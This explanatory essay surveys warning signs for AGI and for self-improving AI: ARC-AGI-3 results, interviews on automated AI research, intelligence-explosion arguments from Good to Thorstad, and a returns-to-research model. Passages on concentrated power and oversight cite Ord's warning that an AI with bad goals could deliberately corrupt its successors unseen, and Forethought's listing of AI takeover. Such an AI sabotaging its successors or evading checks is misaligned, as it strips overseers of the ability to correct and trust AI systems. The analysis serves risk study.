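Development seems to have departed from this map, which would lead an observer to expect a breakthrough in memory first and then rapid progress in several directions. Developers train large language models on a huge amount of text and then mostly leave their internal settings alone, so a model does not absorb what it learns on the job as an employee would. Kinas (2026) summarised interviews with the heads of leading AI companies and other prominent figures in January 2026, and lists continual learning among the things they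 thought were still missing. Long-term memory was also GPT-5's particular weakness in the ten-domain test by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues.

Yet AI improved enormously without that breakthrough. Engineers partly made up for the missing memory by letting models read very long documents and keep notes in files. Someone who had watched only for flexible memory since 2020 would have missed most of the progress. The canary may still be right, since high-level machine intelligence, as the paper defines it, may need continual learning. But a canary can be a requirement for the final goal and still give no warning of large changes that happen earlier.

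The problem with the other 2020 canary, symbol-like representations, is that it is much harder to detect than mathematical reasoning, which the map places after it. Mathematical reasoning has reached the level of original research. In May 2026, as The Decoder reported, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. Developers did not first announce that they had solved the problem of representation. Large networks may have formed something suitable during training, but finding out requires difficult study of their internal workings.

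Cremer and Whittlestone expected later research to break vague milestones into smaller ones and add missing links between milestones. They warned that other advances could follow a canary, or early warning sign, so quickly that nobody would have time to prepare. They still preferred an imperfect map to none, because without a shared map each expert would probably rely on a private one that nobody else could check. They also recommended a low bar for calling something a canary, because some wasted monitoring does less harm than a missed warning. They also raised the risk that a good map would help researchers reach the milestones sooner.

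### ARC-AGI-3 and why passing it settled little

A test with a score is less vague than a milestone like "flexible memory". The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It places the player in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. At launch, people could solve every environment, while leading AI models scored under 1%.

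Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard set-up. ARC Prize verified the 100% result, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

ARC Prize published scores for both the standard software and the adapted set-up, but people who accept both scores can still disagree about whether AI has passed. One view is that a general system should manage with the standard software, as a person does. The other is that the adapted set-up only gives the model a fair chance to use abilities it already has, and that a person isn't unintelligent for needing a notebook.

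The gap between set-ups supports one arrow on Cremer and Whittlestone's map, which predicts that better memory helps in unfamiliar environments. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did far better in such an environment when the software preserved its reasoning between steps, although the improvement came from the software rather than the model.

Even an undisputed pass on ARC-AGI-3 would not have settled whether a system was AGI. The test measures how well a system explores and reasons in a new environment, and a model could do that perfectly and still be unable to remember a colleague's instructions from last month. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said in 2024 that passing the first one would not amount to AGI. He proposed instead that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. No single test can establish that, since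 somebody may always think of another task. Scores on the preceding test, ARC-AGI-2, had also risen, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

By Chollet's criterion, how long it takes to find a new gap and how long AI takes to close it are more informative than a passing score. ARC-AGI-3 lasted about eight months on the more generous reading. Anyone who checked AI's progress once a year could have seen a score near zero at one review and a perfect score at the next.

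### Moving the goalposts

Critics of milestones object that people redefine a milestone as soon as AI reaches it, as happened with chess. If people do this after every success, no milestone can count as evidence that AGI is near.

Redefining a milestone is sometimes justified, because a machine can reach it without having the ability that made it seem important. This was always possible with Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles on which Etzioni based his question to Alexa. In the comments on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, one reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score from 63% to 71%, with humans at about 92%. Another commented that human-level accuracy would be much less impressive than passing a full Turing test with an expert judge, since developers can more easily tune a system to a narrow, rigid format. That reader discounted the milestone before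 AI had reached it and gave a reason that others could examine.

Waymo's record is also limited evidence of general intelligence. Driving seemed to require a broad understanding of the world, but the company achieved its low crash rate with the help of detailed maps and remote staff, and its cars still have trouble with the unexpected. Conversation is harder to dismiss. Etzioni chose it because he thought it required an understanding of people and things, and models now converse on almost any topic without engineers building a separate system for each. Anyone who says in 2026 that conversation was never a good sign should be able to explain why it looked like one in 2020.

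Several milestones together are harder to dismiss than a single one. In 2020 Etzioni described AI systems as "idiots savants", each good at one narrow task and built separately by hand. Later advances in conversation, medical diagnosis and experimental design came largely from the same kind of general model, rather than from the three separate efforts his description would imply. The milestones that AI has not reached suggest that in late 2026 it was still weak at choosing its own problems, handling rare situations in the physical world and learning continually.

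These advances are also weaker evidence as a set because they have a common origin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of AGI within two years is 10%, and that each of three milestones is twice as likely to be reached if AGI is that near than if it isn't. If the milestones were independent, seeing all three reached would raise the chance to 47%. If a single improvement in language models produced all three, they would count as one piece of evidence, and the chance would rise only to 18%. Experts who name a set of milestones should therefore also record which of them depend on the same abilities. Cremer and Whittlestone's graph does this, though some of its arrows may be wrong.

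### What AI researchers said would change their minds

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 about a different kind of milestone, AI systems that contribute to AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

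Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer asked what milestones might show that AI was speeding up its own development and, often, what evidence would change the person's mind. Twenty-two of the interviews included an answer:

| Milestone | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding ability, including long autonomous work | 8 | AI writes 10,000 lines of code without an error |
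| Demonstrations of autonomous research | 5 | AI trains a modest-sized language model almost unaided |
| Productivity growth | 3 | Companies no longer need human researchers |
| Measured uplift | 3 | AI makes researchers ten times as productive |
| Companies keeping their best models internal | 2 | The most advanced systems are used only inside the laboratory |

The counts are only a rough guide to what AI researchers think. The team invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. The team chose some because they had published on self-improvement, and others because an earlier participant recommended them. One researcher sorted the answers into categories, and no one else checked the sorting.

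Coding was the most popular milestone partly because it is easy to observe. One company researcher looked forward to AI completing tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and by November 2026 METR had measured public models on this scale at up to 27 hours. But 15 participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder. Coding is mostly part of carrying out research, so AI could reach the coding milestone while people still made the decisions that determine how fast research advances.

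A few participants proposed signs of progress on the harder part of research. A doctoral student suggested watching for an AI that proposes a new method of training models and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. A researcher at a large technology company wanted to see AI get better at judging research ideas in fields it had not been trained on. Two others argued that generating ideas is easy and that the difficulty is in telling the good ones from the bad.

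The participants mainly expected companies to hold back research-capable systems to preserve a competitive advantage and save scarce computing power for their own work. The paper's abstract gives the number who expected this as 17 of 25, but its results section gives it as half of the 20 who answered clearly. In November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees thought these could not be released safely. The milestone had been reached, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies were withholding the models because they were valuable for research, dangerous, or both.

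Some participants doubted that any precise threshold would work. A forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a threshold is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to indicate. A researcher at a leading company thought that AI might cross a near-term threshold, such as automating AI research, without much consequence. Looking at the same progress, most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas could remove.

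These milestones concern the ability to do research, whereas the 2020 list consisted mainly of mental faculties. The difference is partly due to the questions asked. Cremer and Whittlestone's experts discussed what deep learning lacked, while the later participants discussed the automation of AI research, so the two studies do not show the same people changing their minds. The older list also included a few research abilities, such as forming hypotheses and choosing a neural network's design, but none became a canary. Etzioni came closer to naming a research ability as a canary with his machine that formulates its own learning problems, which he considered probably the most interesting of his four.

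There are still good reasons for the change. It is easier for outsiders to check whether an AI system has trained a model than whether it has common sense. An AI system that can do research could also bring other milestones closer, including ones nobody has listed. Twenty of the 25 participants counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Some people who expect AI to change society slowly also give it special weight. *AI as Normal Technology*, an influential statement of that view, treats AI as comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, defends this approach as correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gives recursive self-improvement as its example of such a break.

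## Why self-improvement was singled out

The argument for watching self-improvement is decades older than the milestones that Etzioni and others proposed in 2020. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He thought that such a machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Later writers kept his idea but questioned whether the explosion was certain.

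### Good's argument

Good's argument needs four premises, though he did not spell out the last two:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. People will build an ultraintelligent machine and let it design others.
4. Each machine can design a successor that is better by a worthwhile amount, so the gains do not fade away.
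5. Therefore, machine intelligence will leave human intelligence far behind.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. If people design a machine that is a better designer than they are, it can design better things than they could, including a machine better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine. But this reasoning doesn't establish how large each improvement will be, and a series of improvements can go on forever without adding up to much.

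If each machine is 10% more capable than the last, then after 49 generations the newest is more than 100 times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, no later machine will ever be more than about 21% more capable than the first.

Good was hopeful about the machine. He wrote that human survival depended on building it early, and that it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Most current worry about self-improvement is about whether that condition would be met.

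### From seed AI to a question about returns

Good's machine starts out better than people at everything. Around 2000, Yudkowsky described a less capable starting point, which he called a seed AI. In an announcement preserved by the Foresight Institute as *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he explained that a seed AI can understand and rewrite its own source code. *Seed AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, adds that the program would probably have minimal intelligence at first and reach human level over many rewrites. On this view, self-improvement comes before AGI and is the way to reach it.

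Most of what today's language models can do comes from billions of numbers set automatically during training, and nobody can edit these numbers the way a programmer edits code. AI therefore improves its successors by helping with research, and the results take effect when a company trains the next model. Each round needs a lot of computing power and often takes months, so people have more time to notice than they would if a program rewrote itself overnight.

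In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that human-level AI will arrive, that AI smarter than any human will soon follow, and that this will soon lead to superintelligence, which he described as being as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. In his account, only the last step requires machines to design better machines. People can get just past human level with ordinary engineering, because those who have built a human-level system can usually improve their method.

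Chalmers considered the proportionality thesis the "most crucial assumption" in that final step. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The halving gains described above are his example of how it could fail. In its defence, he pointed out that a fairly small advantage in ability let Turing design a computer, while an average person would design nothing of importance. This is weak support, because Turing built on other people's work and thousands of engineers then improved his.

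Chalmers also noticed that the thesis depends on how one measures intelligence. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He showed that the argument doesn't need general intelligence, only some ability that helps a system create others with more of the same ability. His example is programming. This version fits the present better than Good's, because AI companies can observe programming skill far more easily than they can measure intelligence.

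Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turned the proportionality thesis into a question about investment. If an AI puts its abilities into improving itself, how much more ability does it get back? He introduced the question with the nuclear reactor that Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the uranium pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. The doubling was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. Without that delay, the same factor of 1.0006 would have doubled the count every tenth of a second.

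In the hours before the chain reaction became self-sustaining, Fermi's team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, and each time the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. Someone with only the graph would have seen a series of false starts, with no warning of which pull would be different. Fermi had calculated which pull it would be, and said beforehand that the count would not level off. Yudkowsky used the reactor as an illustration, not as evidence about AI, and stressed that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do the equivalent calculation.

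He described three outcomes, using the same multiplication factor loosely:

| Return on reinvested ability | Argument for it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Many problems need exponentially more computing for each further gain | AI improves slowly and people remain competitive with it |
| Slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and has grown at a roughly steady rate | AI gradually speeds up growth, and people have some chance to react |
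| Far above 1 | Human evolution did not need exponentially more time for each advance, and people have never been able to reinvest discoveries in better brains | One AI pulls far ahead of everyone in a short time |

Yudkowsky expected the last of these. His evidence from evolution is weak, and he partly admitted this by calling his summary of it incredibly oversimplified. Evolution works by trial and error over millions of years, so how hard a step was for evolution is a poor guide to how hard it will be for engineers.

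### Bostrom's crossover

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a name to the moment when the feedback takes over. He called it the crossover, a point beyond which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions and no longer from other people's work on it. He also proposed a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

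In symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (R) is how much effort each gain requires.

After the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system, so suppose that effort O grows in proportion to intelligence I, as O = cI. If recalcitrance R is constant, then dI/dt = (c/R)I, and intelligence grows exponentially, as I(t) = I₀e^(ct/R). A system that is twice as intelligent puts in twice the effort and so improves twice as fast. If effort were constant as well as recalcitrance, intelligence would grow only linearly.

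Exponential growth can also be slow. If c/R is 2% a year, the system takes about 35 years to double its intelligence. At 70% a year it takes one year.

Suppose that people contribute a fixed amount of effort and the AI's contribution is added to it. At the crossover the two are equal, so progress is twice as fast as people could make it alone. If the AI then becomes ten times as capable and recalcitrance hasn't risen, progress is eleven times as fast as people could make it alone. A company at the crossover might therefore look busy but otherwise normal. Much faster progress would come later, or not at all if recalcitrance rose quickly enough.

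*Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 guide for an online reading group on the book, uses Google to show how far most organisations are from a crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster. If its employees spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, this saves them 0.05% of their working time, and Google's next improvement comes very slightly sooner. The feedback would be strong only if Google's products did a large part of its employees' work.

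An AI company is closer to that position because its product can write code and run experiments, which is what its employees do. How close depends on which inputs are counted. If only research work counts, the company could pass the crossover while it still has thousands of staff. If chips, electricity and money count too, it remains far away, since other companies supply most of those. Anyone who uses the crossover as a warning sign should say which inputs they are counting.

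Bostrom thought that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and years, partly because AI might become easier to improve at around human level. For example, a new human-level AI could quickly read the whole internet and learn from it. A commenter on the guide objected that an AI would probably have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Language models have since done that, so little of this sudden improvement is left to gain at human level.

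### Why the onset might be decisive

One reason to single out self-improvement over other abilities that would matter a great deal, such as medical skill or good driving, is that it could shorten the time left to react. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), argues that self-improvement would probably speed up the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, which includes safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Models would also improve more between releases, so people would have less opportunity to learn from moderately powerful systems before they encountered very powerful ones.

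How much this matters depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away at the ordinary pace of progress. If research becomes four times as fast, it arrives in nine months, which is too short for most legislation. If research becomes 1.3 times as fast, it arrives in about 28 months, and most plans would still work. Safety research could speed up too, as the Anthropic project in which AI agents designed safety experiments suggests. But parliaments, courts and treaty negotiations would still move at their usual pace, so the argument is strongest for responses that need governments.

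Self-improvement could also speed up progress on other capabilities more than any other milestone on the usual lists would. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year. The estimate multiplies three annual trends: chips give 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become three times as efficient. If AI researchers made two years of algorithmic progress in one, algorithms would become nine times as efficient that year, and effective computing power would grow about 34-fold even if the other two trends continued at the same rate.

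More effective computing power does not help equally with everything. Chalmers pointed out that an explosion in one ability spreads only to connected abilities, and he thought such a connection more plausible for doing science than for being happy. AI that is better at AI research can probably build better systems for mathematics, programming and other computer work. It has less effect where progress depends on patients, factories or roads. Waymo's cars were still driving into closed construction zones in November 2026, six months after an AI model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. "Every other capability" is therefore too strong, but many capabilities would be affected.

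Self-improvement could also concentrate power. Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and progress at both becomes ten times as fast. If the rival stays three months behind, the gap between them grows to what used to be thirty months of progress. Ord thinks this would make a winner-takes-all outcome more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, lists takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI.

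This depends on secrecy. If rivals can copy a discovery within weeks, by hiring people who know about it or by studying the finished product, a fast leader speeds up its rivals too. The companies reportedly keep their strongest models internal, which makes copying harder. They can't keep everything internal, though, because they need customers to pay for their computing.

The effect on human oversight is easier to predict. If AI does ten times as much research and the same number of people check it, each piece of work gets a tenth of the attention, unless AI does the checking as well. Many other industries could face this problem when they automate, but in AI research mistakes can also pass from one system to the next. Ord warns that a single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all of its successors, and anyone who later inspected one might find no clean version to compare it with.

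Companies can choose to keep people in charge, but doing so slows them down. Yudkowsky made this point in 2013 about a careful project that requires its AI to prove that each change to itself is safe. The requirement would delay self-improvement and put the project at a disadvantage to less careful rivals. As with a slowdown, a rule that bound all competitors could prevent much of this disadvantage.

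The last reason self-improvement is useful as an early warning is that AI research may be one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI can automate. Most of it happens on computers, so it doesn't require robots or a professional licence. Many of its results are also easy to check, such as whether a program runs or whether a new training method lowers a model's error. When answers can be checked automatically, developers can also reward a model for them automatically, which is why AI has improved so quickly at mathematics and code. One of the main disputes about self-improvement is whether this progress will extend to the parts of research that are harder to check.

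### One project or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 2000s that improvement would spread across an economy and that no single system would pull far ahead. He and Yudkowsky debated the question on a blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson thinks of intelligence as skill at many mental tasks, each of which depends on its own well-tuned parts in a brain or in software, with no single place where a project could improve them all. He compared one project inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith inventing industry, which in fact required thousands of inventions and was spread across thousands of places.

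He also asked why one small project should improve software so much faster than the rest of the world, where people are already trying as hard as they can. A team that invents a better tool usually sells it, because the income pays for further work, and then everybody's tools improve. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional bigger one, so he expected plenty of warning as AI advanced. He also put human-level AI at least a century away. That forecast looks far too cautious now that AI does original research in mathematics, but the argument about many small steps doesn't depend on it.

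Yudkowsky replied that improvements spread only where there is a channel for them. China's economy has grown faster than Australia's because it can import knowledge from other countries. But early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their useful mutations could not pass into the chimpanzee population. He thought AI projects might be more like the two species if their designs were incompatible and they kept their research secret. He added that if the return on reinvestment was very high, one project would win regardless, since no rival would make the same discovery in the same short period. He conceded that programmers who shared their chess programs had made faster progress, and said this had moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

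So far Hanson has been right about the scale of the work. The systems of 2026 come from companies with enormous computing bills and large staffs, and no small team has built a program that quickly surpassed them. Yudkowsky was closer to right about secrecy, since the leading companies publish much less of what they learn than academic researchers do.

The two sides are closer on the choice of warning signs, though, than the debate suggests. In Hanson's model, an economy with machines that can do human work doubles in between a month and a year, whereas in 2014 he put the usual doubling time at about fifteen years. If he is right, the start of self-improvement is a poor warning that one company will take over the world, but it could still be a good warning that the world is about to change faster than its institutions can manage.

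### Whether fast growth could last

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that a long period of accelerating growth would then leave people orders of magnitude behind. Even steady exponential growth is often too slow to produce such a gap. At 2% a year, it takes almost 350 years for something to become a thousand times as large, compared with twenty years if it doubles every two years.

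Defenders of an intelligence explosion therefore often assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. Bostrom's formula gives this result if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In one version of the model that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its original level by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that such an unusual forecast needs very strong evidence and that nobody has supplied it.

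Thorstad uses world population as a good example of how such forecasts fail. Mid-twentieth-century growth was so fast that a well-known 1960 paper fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100. He expects something similar in AI because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Engineers kept doubling the power of computer chips on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but their research was only an eighteenth as productive at the end of that period as at the start.

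The example of computer chips can support either side. Chips kept improving because the industry added enough labour and money to make up for the harder problems. Thorstad says this could not go on, since no industry can multiply its researchers forever. But AI systems that do research are software, and a company with enough computing power could run a great many of them. Whether their labour would more than offset the growing difficulty depends on the returns to research effort.

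It also matters how much growth would count as an explosion. Thorstad criticises the forecast that machines will end up far beyond human understanding, which depends on a long period of growth. Self-improvement could be a useful warning sign with much less growth than that. If it compressed five years of progress into one and then stalled, he would be right about the long run, but governments would still have lost four years they had expected to have to prepare. Ord makes a related point about the mathematics. He doubts that anyone in the field believes AI capability will become infinite, but a hyperbola could still describe a large part of the rise before something stops it.

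Genewein and colleagues accept that sustained hyperbolic growth is a strong assumption and that growth in nature usually flattens into an S-shaped curve. They add that the automation of AI research has only just begun, so nobody knows where the curve would flatten. They recommend tracking how much of the research AI does, a modest step that could prove very useful for forecasting. Someone who agreed with Thorstad about the likely outcome could also support this, since the tracking would help show whether he was right.

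### What the "self" is

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tech Policy Press, 17 November 2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is. He accepts that models have become much better at code and mathematics, which he attributes largely to training on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. But he thinks people are wrong to infer that the same models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves. Every automated improvement loop needs a signal that stands in for human judgement, and while a test can provide one for a program, no such test exists for deciding which research is worth doing.

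He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it is only noise. Copies of one model share the same training, so a thousand of them working together may converge on the same ideas. His best evidence is a study from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had to answer the research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, without seeing the papers. The human researchers graded the results. The agents did very badly at everything except the engineering. They kept pursuing approaches that were obviously failing, and they made poor use of feedback.

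This was a serious objection to unaided self-improvement when he wrote. It is weaker against self-improvement in which people still take part, because they can supply the judgement and variety that the models lack. The loop is also less closed than the one between a microphone and a loudspeaker, because when an AI agent tests a new training method, the method can fail, and that result is new information that did not come from the model.

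However, a loop that includes people can't run much faster than they do. If only humans can tell which ideas are promising, AI that is a hundred times faster at coding will mostly produce a backlog for people to review. Under Salvaggio's argument, AI getting better at choosing questions and giving up on bad ones is therefore a more specific sign to watch for than the volume of AI-written code.

### Institutions and the pace of change

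Even if AI speeds up AI research, its effects on the rest of society may come more slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of these effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They expect those capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. Like Salvaggio, they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

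The slow electrification of factories supports the view that workplaces take years to adopt a new technology. A hospital that gets access to a much better model next year will still have to change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. If this is generally true, self-improvement might transform laboratories several years before it transforms most workplaces.

The delay is probably shortest inside the AI companies, where the people who build a model are also its first users. These companies are also the only place where adoption feeds back into the next model. The institutions that are supposed to provide oversight can be slow too. If a legislature takes four years to absorb a new technology, it is no safer because hospitals take ten. Kapoor and colleagues urge institutional reform and call society's resilience to harm the most neglected defence against AI risks,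 and their advice holds however long the delays turn out to be.

### Before AGI or after it

Self-improvement is not necessary for AGI. People have brought AI this far mostly through their own research, and they might reach AGI the same way, using AI as an ordinary tool. Chalmers's argument does not require machines to design AI until after they have passed human level. Evolution produced human intelligence without an intelligent designer, although it took an extremely long time.

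Self-improvement is not sufficient for AGI either. The gains could halve at each step, so that the total improvement levels off at 21%. They could also stay within programming and not extend to other abilities that a definition of AGI includes, such as long-term memory. Or people could stop the process, which Chalmers considered the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion.

Self-improvement might come only after AGI, which would make it useless as a warning. Good's argument begins with a machine that is already better than people at everything. Bostrom asked what happens once human-level AI exists, and Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence. But they also say that partial versions are plausibly under way already, as when AI produces or selects training data for the next model.

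Yudkowsky tried to work out how capable an AI would have to be to start an intelligence explosion. At the lower end, a program that speeds up other programs can be run on its own code over and over, but this has never started an explosion. At the upper end, he imagined a fast, tireless copy of the mathematician John von Neumann working on AI, which he thought would surely be enough if anything was. He guessed that the threshold lay between these, well below Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AI that was very good at computer science could reach it while being poor at, for example, persuading people.

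He also described a case in which the threshold would be high. Just as mice would do little better than chance at redesigning mice, AI systems might contribute almost nothing to improving AI until they were about as good as human computer scientists. The experience of 2026 counts against the most extreme version of this. The onset has been gradual, since AI already does much of the engineering in AI research though no one has shown that it can do the whole job. That version could still be true of choosing what to work on, where the agents in Salvaggio's example failed.

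Whether self-improvement comes before AGI thus depends on its degree. AI was assisting with AI research before AGI by almost any definition, but such help is too common to be much of a warning. AI that builds its successor unaided would be a much stronger sign, but it might not appear until AGI had arrived. AI that does most of the research under human direction might come between the two, when people could still slow it down.

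## The point at which improvement sustains itself

Economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate when AI progress would sustain itself, as Fermi did for the chain reaction in his reactor. They use equations that describe how much progress research produces in other fields. The equations give an exact threshold, but their inputs are so uncertain that fully automated AI research could fall on either side of it.

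### A model of the feedback loop

One of the simplest versions is in the white paper that Hinton and others published in September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It describes progress in AI software with one equation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality, meaning how good the algorithms, data and code are. If A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much.
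- dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
- E is research labour, which includes both people and AI systems that do the work of people.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

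The equation leaves out better chips because they take years to design and manufacture. A company can use better software almost immediately, so a fast feedback loop could form in software.

As long as people do the research, a company has to keep hiring to maintain its pace. In the paper's main example, where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, research labour must grow by about 65% for each doubling of software quality, or progress slows down.

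Full automation changes this because the automated researchers run on chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of software quality then brings 100% more labour when only 65% more is needed, and the surplus makes the next doubling faster. Substituting E = kA turns the equation into dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), where k and c are constants. The percentage growth rate of A rises over time if λ is greater than β.

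The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r. Under full automation, progress speeds up if r is above 1, stays at the same rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. In the example r is about 1.39.

The least secure step in this argument concerns software improvements that make AI more capable without making it cheaper to run. These improvements produce better researchers but not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that better researchers add to E in the same proportion, but call this assumption potentially questionable.

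### Two examples

The example starts from an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the current pace takes about 8.5 doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. Those nine doublings would take about 17 months in total, after which AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year.

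To see what happens when r is below 1, suppose that λ is only half as large, at 0.70, and everything else stays the same. Then r is about 0.69, and each doubling takes about 24% longer than the one before:

| | r = 1.39 | r = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.9 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 25 months |
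| Total for nine doublings | 17 months | 111 months |
| Pace after nine doublings | More than 10 times the starting pace | About a seventh of the starting pace |

After 17 months, software quality has risen about 500-fold in the first case and eightfold in the second. Neither curve can continue indefinitely. If r stayed at 1.39, software quality would become infinite about 19 months after the start. Chan and colleagues don't expect that, because computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but they don't know how much progress would come first.

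The date of the tenfold pace also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not only on r. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, while economists usually assume that the speed would less than double. If λ were 1 and β were small enough to keep r at 1.39, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months.

Progress can also speed up greatly when r is below 1, because automation may add a lot of labour at once. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI alone has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current systems.

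Suppose, much more modestly, that full automation multiplied research labour by ten on the first day, and that r was 0.69 as in the table. Progress would jump to about five times today's pace and then slow. It would be back at today's pace after about 15 months, but by then the software would have advanced as much as it would in almost three years at today's pace. An r below 1 therefore rules out a sustained acceleration, but a short and very disruptive one could still happen.

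### Estimates of r

The values in the worked example are averages from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI. They compared estimates of how fast software had improved in three areas of AI with the number of papers published in each area, which stood in for research labour. Their central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals were wide:

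- 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision
- 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error
- 1.07 to 3.21 for language models

Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort using OpenAI's staff and computing since 2022, and those figures imply an r of about 0.96.

The estimates may be too high because they come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when trained with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones otherwise. Some of the apparent gains from better software may therefore have depended on having more chips.

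Estimates of r may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better software for using tools. They can also leave out research from outside the field being measured, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique used in language models. If this uncounted research effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, total effort grew more slowly than it appeared to, and the true r is higher.

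Another problem is that these estimates mostly measure how efficiently companies train AI, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it uses trained AI. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tries to correct this. He estimates that the efficiency of running AI on a fixed set of tasks has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading companies have risen about 2.4-fold. This gives returns of 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. A small error in either growth rate could put the central estimate below the threshold.

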